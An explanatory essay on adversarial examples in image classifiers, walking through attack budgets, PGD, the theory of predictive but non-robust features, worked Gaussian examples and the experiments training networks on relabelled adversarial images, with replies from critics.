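# Adversarial Vulnerability from Predictive but Non-Robust Features, and Whether It Is Good Design

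## What is an adversarial example, and what does training reward?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person sees no relevant difference. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly, altered the pixels in ways that were hard to see, and got the network to label picture after picture an ostrich.

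For several years most researchers treated such errors as defects. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these tiny changes alter patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the correct label in ordinary data. On that view, the network is using real information. Whether such a network is well made depends partly on what its training rewarded.

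### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns a label such as "panda". A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers because it has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. In a neural network, the function also depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of setting them.

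The pictures and their labels come from a data distribution, which determines how common each image-label pair is. Nobody can write this distribution down for natural photographs, so engineers work with samples from it. They fit the parameters on a training set and check the result on a separate test set.

To fit the parameters they need a measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture, which is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is about 4.6. Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on unmodified data as small as possible:

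$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, D the data distribution and L the loss. In practice the average runs over the training set. The usual training method is gradient descent, which computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest), takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained model's standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly.

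*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum essay, explains that the same calculus works on the picture. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

### The attack and its budget

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every input value up or down by 0.007, choosing the direction by the sign of the gradient. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

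No program can check whether a person sees a relevant difference, so researchers use a distance instead. They set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. One common distance between two images is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. Another is ℓ2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 is a common choice for small colour pictures. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once. If every value moves by the full 8 levels, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.7 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of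 1.7 would also allow the attacker to flip two values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A model can resist one kind of change and fail against the other, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies both the distance measure and ε.

Within a budget, the standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test. Under the ℓ∞ distance it runs like this:

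1. Start from the original image plus a random change that stays inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

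In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8. The panda attack is the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, which spends the whole budget in a single move.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change found within the budget. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change, so measured robust accuracy may be too high. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that gradient methods would not find much worse changes. Other measurements did turn out to be too high, and *Are adversarial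 examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists a series of published defences that stronger attacks soon broke.

The gap between the two accuracies can be enormous. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the standard way classified 99.2% of test images correctly. Under the one-step attack, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the figure fell to 6.4%. (That budget is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the digits stay legible.)

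Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Their adversarial perturbations were roughly sixteen times smaller and reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning problem. Instead of the average loss on clean images, it minimises the average loss on images perturbed as harmfully as possible:

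$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where S is the set of changes the budget allows. At each step the engineer runs PGD on the current batch and then updates the parameters on the perturbed pictures, which yields real but incomplete resistance.

### Errors that different models share

An adversarial example made for one model often fools a separately trained model. This is called transfer, and it shaped the debate about what causes adversarial examples more than any other observation.

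Szegedy and colleagues tested it by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, training a network on each, and making adversarial examples against the first network. At their original size, these examples had little effect on the second network, which had an error rate of 5.9% on them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the team enlarged the perturbations from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

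Different models also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

This finding was hard to square with the most natural first guess, overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training sample that do not hold in the wider distribution. Two samples with no pictures in common contain different accidental patterns, so two overfitted models should make different mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares them to two programs that different people wrote in a hurry. Both will have bugs, but it would be odd if they had the same one. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to one model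 or one training set.

Averaging the predictions of several networks did not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starts, and the ensemble misclassified 87.9% of the adversarial examples designed to fool only one of them. If the errors came from quirks unique to each network, averaging should have cancelled them out.

The two networks in the split-data experiment were trained on halves drawn from the same distribution, and they shared a design and training method. The transfer of adversarial examples between them is therefore evidence against accidents of the sample as the cause, but by itself it cannot show whether the cause lies in the data or in how networks learn.

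### Explanations before 2019

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that models have "blind spots". Adversarial inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies close to every ordinary image, much as a rational number lies close to every real number. This would explain how a model can be highly accurate on a test set and still make errors near every image. It does not explain why separate models have blind spots in the same places.

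Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of a weight. With 1,000 inputs, weights of magnitude 1 and ε = 0.01, the sum grows by 10. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and move it by about 0.3.

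Their simplest test supports the argument. A logistic regression, which is purely linear and has little capacity to overfit, told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, but this rose to 99% under attack. The argument may also help explain why attacks transfer between models. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in another.

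The evidence for deep networks is more mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response was less linear along the path from an image to its adversarial counterpart than in random directions. Under the linear account, the response along that path should be a single straight stretch. Linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but it probably does not describe how they arise in deep networks.

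Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that, despite their high test accuracy, these classifiers have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. They compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a facade that looks sound on naturally occurring data but turns out to be fake on other inputs.

A third explanation came from geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which a network decides whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 around the same centre. In 500 dimensions, their network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet when they searched for errors on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25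 apart.

Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, and all the errors form a cap around one pole, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from the other points. In 500 dimensions the cap still reaches almost to the equator, and Gilmer and colleagues' formula puts the average distance from a point on the sphere to the cap at about 0.1. No model with the same error rate can make that average distance larger.

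Photographs do not fill a sphere evenly, though. For MNIST, the same team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at a distance of 1.3. Geometry therefore allowed a much more robust classifier than training produced. Shafahi and colleagues, who proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain classes of problem, likewise concluded that the main cause in real datasets is the data distribution, not the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats the geometric results as a warning that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

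### What standard training rewards

Gilmer and colleagues ran another experiment on the spheres. They took a simple network that can solve the task perfectly, set its parameters by hand so that it made no errors anywhere, and then continued standard training. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The training procedure was working correctly. It traded a higher worst-case loss for a lower average loss because its objective included only the average.

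Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that standard training does not require resistance to adversarial examples, so this requirement has to be added. Ilyas and colleagues went further, arguing that if the objective is accuracy on the data distribution, any pattern that helps predict the label is worth using. A texture that no person can see is as useful as a tail or a pair of ears if it is equally predictive. Some of these patterns are fragile, so a change within the budget can erase or reverse them. This fragility does not reduce accuracy on unmodified data. It would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since separate models trained on the same distribution would learn the same patterns and fail together when an attacker alters them.

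The "Potemkin village" verdict then seems weaker, because a fragile pattern that predicts the label carries information about it, whereas a painted front has nothing behind it. The training environment consists of the data distribution and the loss, and it rewards only average performance on its own data. Is a model that uses every predictive signal in that environment, including the fragile ones, well designed for it?

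## What makes a feature predictive but not robust?

Ilyas and colleagues defined predictive but non-robust features exactly for the simplest kind of task, which has two classes. The label y is either +1 or −1, for example +1 for dogs and −1 for cats.

### The definitions

A feature is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number. It might score how furry an animal looks, or compute a weighted sum of all 3,072 pixel values that has no meaning to people. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each feature so that its mean over the data distribution D is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it seem more informative.

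They call a feature ρ-useful, for some number ρ above 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

E is the average over image-label pairs from D. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so its average is their correlation. A feature unrelated to the label scores 0, and one that always equals the label scores 1. "Useful" here means predictive.

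A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if it also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, such as every change with an ℓ2 length of at most ε. The symbol inf means the lowest value the attacker can reach for each input, and the formula then averages these lowest values over the inputs. If this average is still above 0, the feature is robust.

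A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more. Under attack, its average correlation with the true label is therefore negative. It then points to the wrong class on average, so a classifier would do better to ignore it.

Later papers change some details of these definitions. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) counts a feature as useful if it predicts the label more often than always guessing the more common class would. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) let the attacker choose the one change, within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, that does the most damage to the whole model. They call a feature non-robust if it correlates with a different class after that change. This is closer to a real attack, because a real attacker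 can't choose a separate change for each feature.

These definitions allow for adversarial examples that work without altering a predictive feature, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs."

### Why the standard loss treats them alike

In this framework, a classifier adds up its features with weights and returns the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

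F is the set of features, w_f is the weight on feature f, and b is a constant. A deep network fits this description if its features are the outputs of its second-to-last layer, because the last layer only weights and adds them.

The simplest loss that falls as this total agrees better with the label is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b + \sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the two classes are equally common, the term with b averages to zero, which leaves

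$$L = -\sum_{f\in F} w_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]$$

Each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, and the loss does not include δ. Two features with the same usefulness and weight therefore lower the loss equally, even if one stays predictive under every change in the budget and the other reverses under a tiny one. (This loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so one has to limit their overall size.) More realistic losses, such as the negative logarithm, depend on more than the average correlation, but still only on unmodified data. Adversarial training puts δ inside the loss, which penalizes fragile features.

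### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. x₁ is normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation 1, and x₂ is normally distributed with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.1. The noise in the two numbers is independent.

A classifier that returns the sign of x₁ has an accuracy of 84.1%. When the label is +1, x₁ has a mean of 1, which is one standard deviation above 0, and the classifier errs only if noise pushes x₁ below 0. A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ is equally accurate, because x₂'s mean of 0.1 is also one standard deviation above 0.

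The best combination is x₁ + 10x₂. When the label is +1, its mean is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The variances of independent quantities add, so its variance is 1² + (10 × 0.1)² = 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. The mean is 2/1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations from 0, and accuracy rises to 92.1%.

If an attacker shifts x₂ by 0.2 against the label, the total changes by 10 × 0.2 = 2, which cancels the mean exactly, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. If the classifier uses x₁ alone, the same shift in x₁ only lowers the mean from 1 to 0.8, so accuracy falls to 78.8%.

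| Classifier | Mean ÷ standard deviation | Accuracy | Mean ÷ standard deviation after a shift of 0.2 | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1 | 84% | 0.8 (shift in x₁) | 79% |
| x₂ alone | 1 | 84% | −1 (shift in x₂) | 16% |
| x₁ + 10x₂ | 1.41 | 92% | 0 (shift in x₂) | 50% |

The formal definitions give the same verdict. For a feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that usefulness under attack has a simple form:

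$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the second, a is the list of weights, ‖a‖_* is how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of that sum over the whole distribution. A feature is therefore fragile if an attacker can move it far relative to how much it varies in ordinary data.

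Over both classes together, the standard deviation of x₁ is √2, or about 1.41 (the variance is 1 from the noise plus 1 from the gap between the classes), and that of x₂ is about 0.141. The usefulness of x₁ is 1/1.41 = 0.71, and that of x₂ is 0.1/0.141 = 0.71. With ε = 0.2, the usefulness of x₁ falls to 0.71 − 0.2/1.41 = 0.57, and that of x₂ falls to 0.71 − 0.2/0.141 = −0.71. So both features are useful, but only x₁ is robust.

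Multiplying x₂ by ten would give it the same distribution as x₁, so only scale distinguishes the robust number from the fragile one in the unmodified data. A penalty on large weights would favour x₁, because x₂ needs a weight ten times as large to have the same influence, but the engineer would have to add that penalty. Dropping x₂ lowers accuracy on unmodified data by eight percentage points and has no benefit if that accuracy is the only goal.

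### Two ways to measure distance

The example is a small case of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed in general. In this model, the points in each class are normally distributed, with one class centred on μ\* and the other on −μ\*. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ\*, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. In the example, μ\* is (1, 0.1) and Σ\* contains the variances 1 and 0.01.

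The learner picks the mean and covariance that make the training data most probable. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the resulting classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the earlier weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10.

A classifier like this in effect measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance). A step of 0.2 uses the same amount of the attacker's ℓ2 budget in either direction, but it covers 0.2 standard deviations along x₁ and 2 along x₂. The classifier is vulnerable in directions where a step is small in ℓ2 norm but large relative to the data's standard deviation.

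Theorem 1 quantifies this mismatch. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a point is under the model of its own class. The attacker tries to raise it but pays a price C for the length of the change. (The theorem states the price in terms of plain length, but the proof uses squared length.) Up to a constant factor, the attack increases the average loss of the standard model by

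$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

where d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For uncorrelated coordinates with variances σᵢ², this becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

The penalty C must be large enough that C times the smallest variance exceeds 1, or the attacker would gain without limit. In the example, C must be above 100. At C = 200, x₁ contributes about 0.01 to the sum and x₂ contributes 3. If the total variance of 1.01 were split equally between the two coordinates, the whole sum would be only 0.04. The theorem generalizes this result to show that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data spread equally in all directions. The data's distance is then a constant multiple of the attacker's distance,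 so there is no mismatch to exploit.

This formula does not include the class means, so a narrow direction that carried no information about the label would add as much to the attacked loss as x₂ does. But the classifier would give that direction a weight of zero, so an attacker could not change the prediction by moving a point along it. The theorem therefore measures how improbable an attacker can make points look, which is related to causing misclassification but not identical to it.

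Theorem 2 describes what the learner finds if it trains on attacked data. Under this loss, the attacker pushes each point away from the centre of its own class, and the push is largest relative to the spread in narrow directions. The clouds get wider, and the learner fits the wider clouds. It still finds the true mean, but its covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

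where λ is a number that falls as the budget ε grows. With no attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns the true covariance Σ\*. As ε grows, the term with the identity matrix matters more, and that matrix corresponds to ordinary straight-line distance. Robust training thus blends the data's distance with the attacker's. Ilyas and colleagues proved this for budgets below some limit and for an attacker who has to keep to the budget only on average, a difference that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows.

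With only two dimensions, the formula is not exact for a strict budget, but it still illustrates how the blend works. With ε = 0.2, the learned variances are about 1.11 and 0.086 instead of 1 and 0.01. The weight on x₂ drops from ten times the weight on x₁ to about 1.3 times. The new classifier correctly classifies 87% of unmodified inputs and 79% after the worst change of length 0.2. Using x₁ alone gives 84% and 79%, so the blended classifier keeps part of the information in x₂ with almost no loss of robustness.

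A third theorem concerns the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training improves this gradient's alignment with the line between the two class means, in the worst case over possible means. In the example, the angle between the gradient and that line is about 79 degrees for the standard classifier and about 47 degrees for the robust one. They suggest this is one reason the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful to people.

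*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to attackers with an arbitrary measure of distance. The model is also linear, but it has separate matrices for the spread of the data, the changes the attacker can make and the changes the engineer defends against. They found that defending some directions reduces accuracy and defending others does not, so a mismatch between the two distances does not by itself determine how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

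### Robust to which changes?

The line between robust and non-robust features depends on how we choose to measure the size of the attacker's changes. Suppose x₂ is a length in centimetres and we convert it to millimetres. It now has mean y and standard deviation 1, like x₁. With a budget of 0.2 in the new units, x₂ is as robust as x₁, although it carries the same information as before.

Which of two features is robust can even switch. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using a task that other researchers had designed to make accuracy conflict with robustness. One coordinate, x₀, equals the label y with some fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates each have a tiny mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, so each one alone barely helps predict the label, but their sum predicts it well.

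Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. When the label is +1, the sum has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower all 10,000 coordinates by that amount, which moves the mean of the sum from 300 to −300. The sum is therefore not robust under this budget, but x₀ is, because the attacker can change it by only 0.06.

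Suppose the change is instead measured by the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the total can be at most 2. The attacker can still turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2, which is negligible when its mean is 300, so the sum is now the robust feature. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier on their task has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image.

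The conflict is milder on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against several kinds of change at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each kind separately. Their task shows only that robustness to one kind of change can exclude robustness to another.

For photographs, pixel distance is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a model can be robust to changes within a small ε and still react to larger changes that mean nothing to a person. It also shows that if ε is large, the budget may include changes that turn the picture into something else, so a model that ignores them will give the old label to a new object. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their replies to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*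 (2019), that changes within such budgets are a very small subset of those a model should withstand.

A feature that is fragile under attack may still withstand ordinary damage to a picture, such as blur, noise or a change of contrast. Mouton and colleagues tested models on such damage using five medical datasets. On four of them, models that relied mainly on robust features performed better, but on a set of chest X-rays for pneumonia they did not.

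A feature's usefulness also depends on the data distribution and on the task, which for Ilyas and colleagues is predicting a label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter test, which a feature that predicts labels might fail. Under this test, a feature is truly useful only if several different training methods can learn from it, including methods that use no labels.

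### Contrived features

Goh accepted that useful, non-robust features exist but objected that their definition is too broad. To see what such features might look like, Goh broke the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs down into the main patterns along which they vary. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined patterns in two ways to build features that were.

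A feature can be predictive but not robust if it is the sum of many fragile patterns that each barely predict the label. If the patterns are sufficiently uncorrelated with one another, their sum is predictive, much like the sum of 10,000 coordinates in Tramèr and Boneh's task. Goh considers this kind of feature closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. We can extend the two-coordinate example with a third number, x₃, which is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The feature x₁ + 100x₃ predicts the label with 76% accuracy, but a shift of 0.2 in x₃ changes the feature by 20, far more than enough to reverse its prediction. The feature is therefore useful and non-robust by the definition, even though all its information about the label comes from x₁, which is robust, and it is fragile only because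 it includes the useless x₃.

The feature x₁ − 100x₃ is just as fragile as x₁ + 100x₃, but their sum is 2x₁, which is robust. Whether a classifier "uses non-robust features" can therefore depend on how one divides its computation into features. This is also a practical concern for trained networks, because *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled in them.

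If all predictive but non-robust features were mixtures like x₁ + 100x₃, the central claim of Ilyas and colleagues would be false. An attacker would be exploiting noise mixed with a real signal, and the altered pattern would carry no information about the label. Standard training with unlimited data would give x₃ no weight, because it only adds noise, but real networks train on limited data and might well give it some.

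Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image so that a standard network assigned it to another class, following a fixed rule for which class became which. They then relabeled each image as that other class and trained new networks on the results. The new networks classified ordinary test images far better than chance. If the features were mixtures, the perturbation would have reversed only the useless part. The robust part would still have indicated the original class, so the new networks would have learned to connect it with the wrong label and failed on ordinary images.

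That reply shows that at least some of the altered patterns carry real information, though others may still be mixtures. It also doesn't change the definition. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed, so for now the distinction depends on the experiments.

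## Can a network learn to classify from adversarial perturbations alone?

Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim by training new networks only on adversarial examples with wrong labels. If the tiny changes in those pictures were meaningless, the new networks should have learned nothing about ordinary photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues describe two possible worlds. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog until a network labels it "frog". In the first world, the attacker has found a pattern that changes this one network's label but has no connection with frogs in ordinary photographs. A second network trained on many such pictures, all labelled "frog", will learn the pattern, but that won't help it recognise real frogs. In the second world, the pattern also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs, though people don't notice it, so learning it helps the second network recognise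 real frogs.

### The procedure

The experiment runs like this:

1. Train a network in the standard way on correctly labelled pictures. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common design with 50 layers.
2. Take a training picture x with the label y, and choose a target class t.
3. Perturb x within the budget until the trained network assigns it to t.
4. Put the perturbed picture into a new training set with t as its label.
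5. When every picture has gone through steps 2 to 4, train a new network from scratch on the new set alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unmodified pictures with their correct labels.

Step 3 uses PGD to lower the loss for the target instead of raising the loss for the correct label:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', t)$$

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues limited each perturbation to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If an attack spread that evenly over the 3,072 values of a picture, each value would move by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. They also ran the experiment with a limit of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The perturbed pictures look almost identical to the originals, so the whole training set would look mislabelled to a person.

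There were two versions, which differ in how they choose the target.

In the random-label version, each picture's target label is chosen at random from all the classes, with equal probability. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures keep their correct label by chance, but the new labels carry no information about what the original pictures show, so only the perturbation connects a picture with its label.

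In the fixed-permutation version, every picture gets the label of the next class in the list. Every dog becomes a "frog", every frog becomes a "horse", and the trucks, which come last, become "airplanes". The visible content of a picture now predicts its new label perfectly, so a network could fit this training set without using the perturbations, by learning that anything shaped like a dog is a "frog". That network would score close to 0% on ordinary test pictures, below the 10% it would get by guessing. The fixed permutation is the harder test because, to score above 10%, the network must learn from the perturbations even though the training set also contains a visible, reliable cue that leads to the wrong answer.

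### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

The new networks passed both tests. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Crawford and colleagues, includes a replication on CIFAR-10. Its results were close to the original for random labels and about ten points lower than the original for the fixed permutation.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
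|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed permutation | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |
| Guessing evenly among the classes | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chance level for Restricted ImageNet is less clear than the last row suggests. The dataset merges 203 of ImageNet's original categories into nine classes, and 118 of the 203 are dog breeds. If every original category contributes the same number of test pictures, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%, not far below 64.4%. The training labels don't encourage this answer, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and the fixed permutation moves the dog pictures to another label. Still, the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because CIFAR-10's ten classes are the same size.

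There is also a risk that Ilyas and colleagues tuned the training to the test set. They searched over learning rates and other settings, and they could not use held-out pictures from the new training set to check their choices, because those pictures have the same strange labels. They therefore tested the finished networks on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had collected later to imitate the original test set. The random-label network scored 55% and the fixed-permutation network 44%. Both scores were higher than expected given the usual drop in accuracy between the two test sets, so tuning probably does not explain the result.

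### Two signals in one training set

A network trained with the fixed permutation can learn from both the perturbations and the visible content. We can measure how much it learned from each by scoring it twice on the same ordinary pictures. Its accuracy under the correct labels reflects what it learned from the perturbations, while its accuracy under the shifted labels, where "frog" is the right answer for a dog, reflects what it learned from the visible content.

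Ilyas and colleagues' network scored 43.7% under the correct labels and 16.2% under the shifted ones. They then rebuilt the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations usually fail to change such a network's prediction, so they should add little that predicts the target. A new network trained on this set scored 5.8% under the correct labels and 65.5% under the shifted ones. Perturbing and relabelling images is therefore not enough to produce the first result, which also depends on what the attacked network responds to.

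Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-permutation test with a smaller network and different attacks, and found a different balance.

| Attack that produced the training set | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, same budget, attack on an adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
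| Nakkiran, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |

Engstrom and colleagues cite the first row as evidence that networks can rely on non-robust features more than on robust ones. They argue that if the attack had added only a faint trace of the target class, the new network would have relied mainly on the visible content. The network in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run did so. Its score of 23.7% is still well above chance, and far above what a network that had learned only from shapes would score, so it learned something from the perturbations. But which signal dominates depends on the attack, so the first row does not establish a general fact about networks.

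The fixed-permutation result also has a practical consequence, which Nakkiran derived by swapping the names of the labels. Suppose someone perturbs every training photograph of a dog towards "frog" but keeps the correct label, "dog", and does the same for every other class. A person inspecting this training set would find nothing wrong, but a network trained on it would learn to associate the frog pattern with the label "dog", and would often label ordinary frogs as dogs. By the original figures, an attacker limited to perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5 could make a CIFAR-10 network give the wrong, shifted label 43.7% of the time.

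### Do robust features leak into the random labels?

The online journal Distill published comments on the experiment, with replies, in August 2019. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the random-label network might be learning from robust features after all. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can push it slightly towards the target. When the labels are random, even a slight push may be enough to learn from, because the visible content gives no competing signal.

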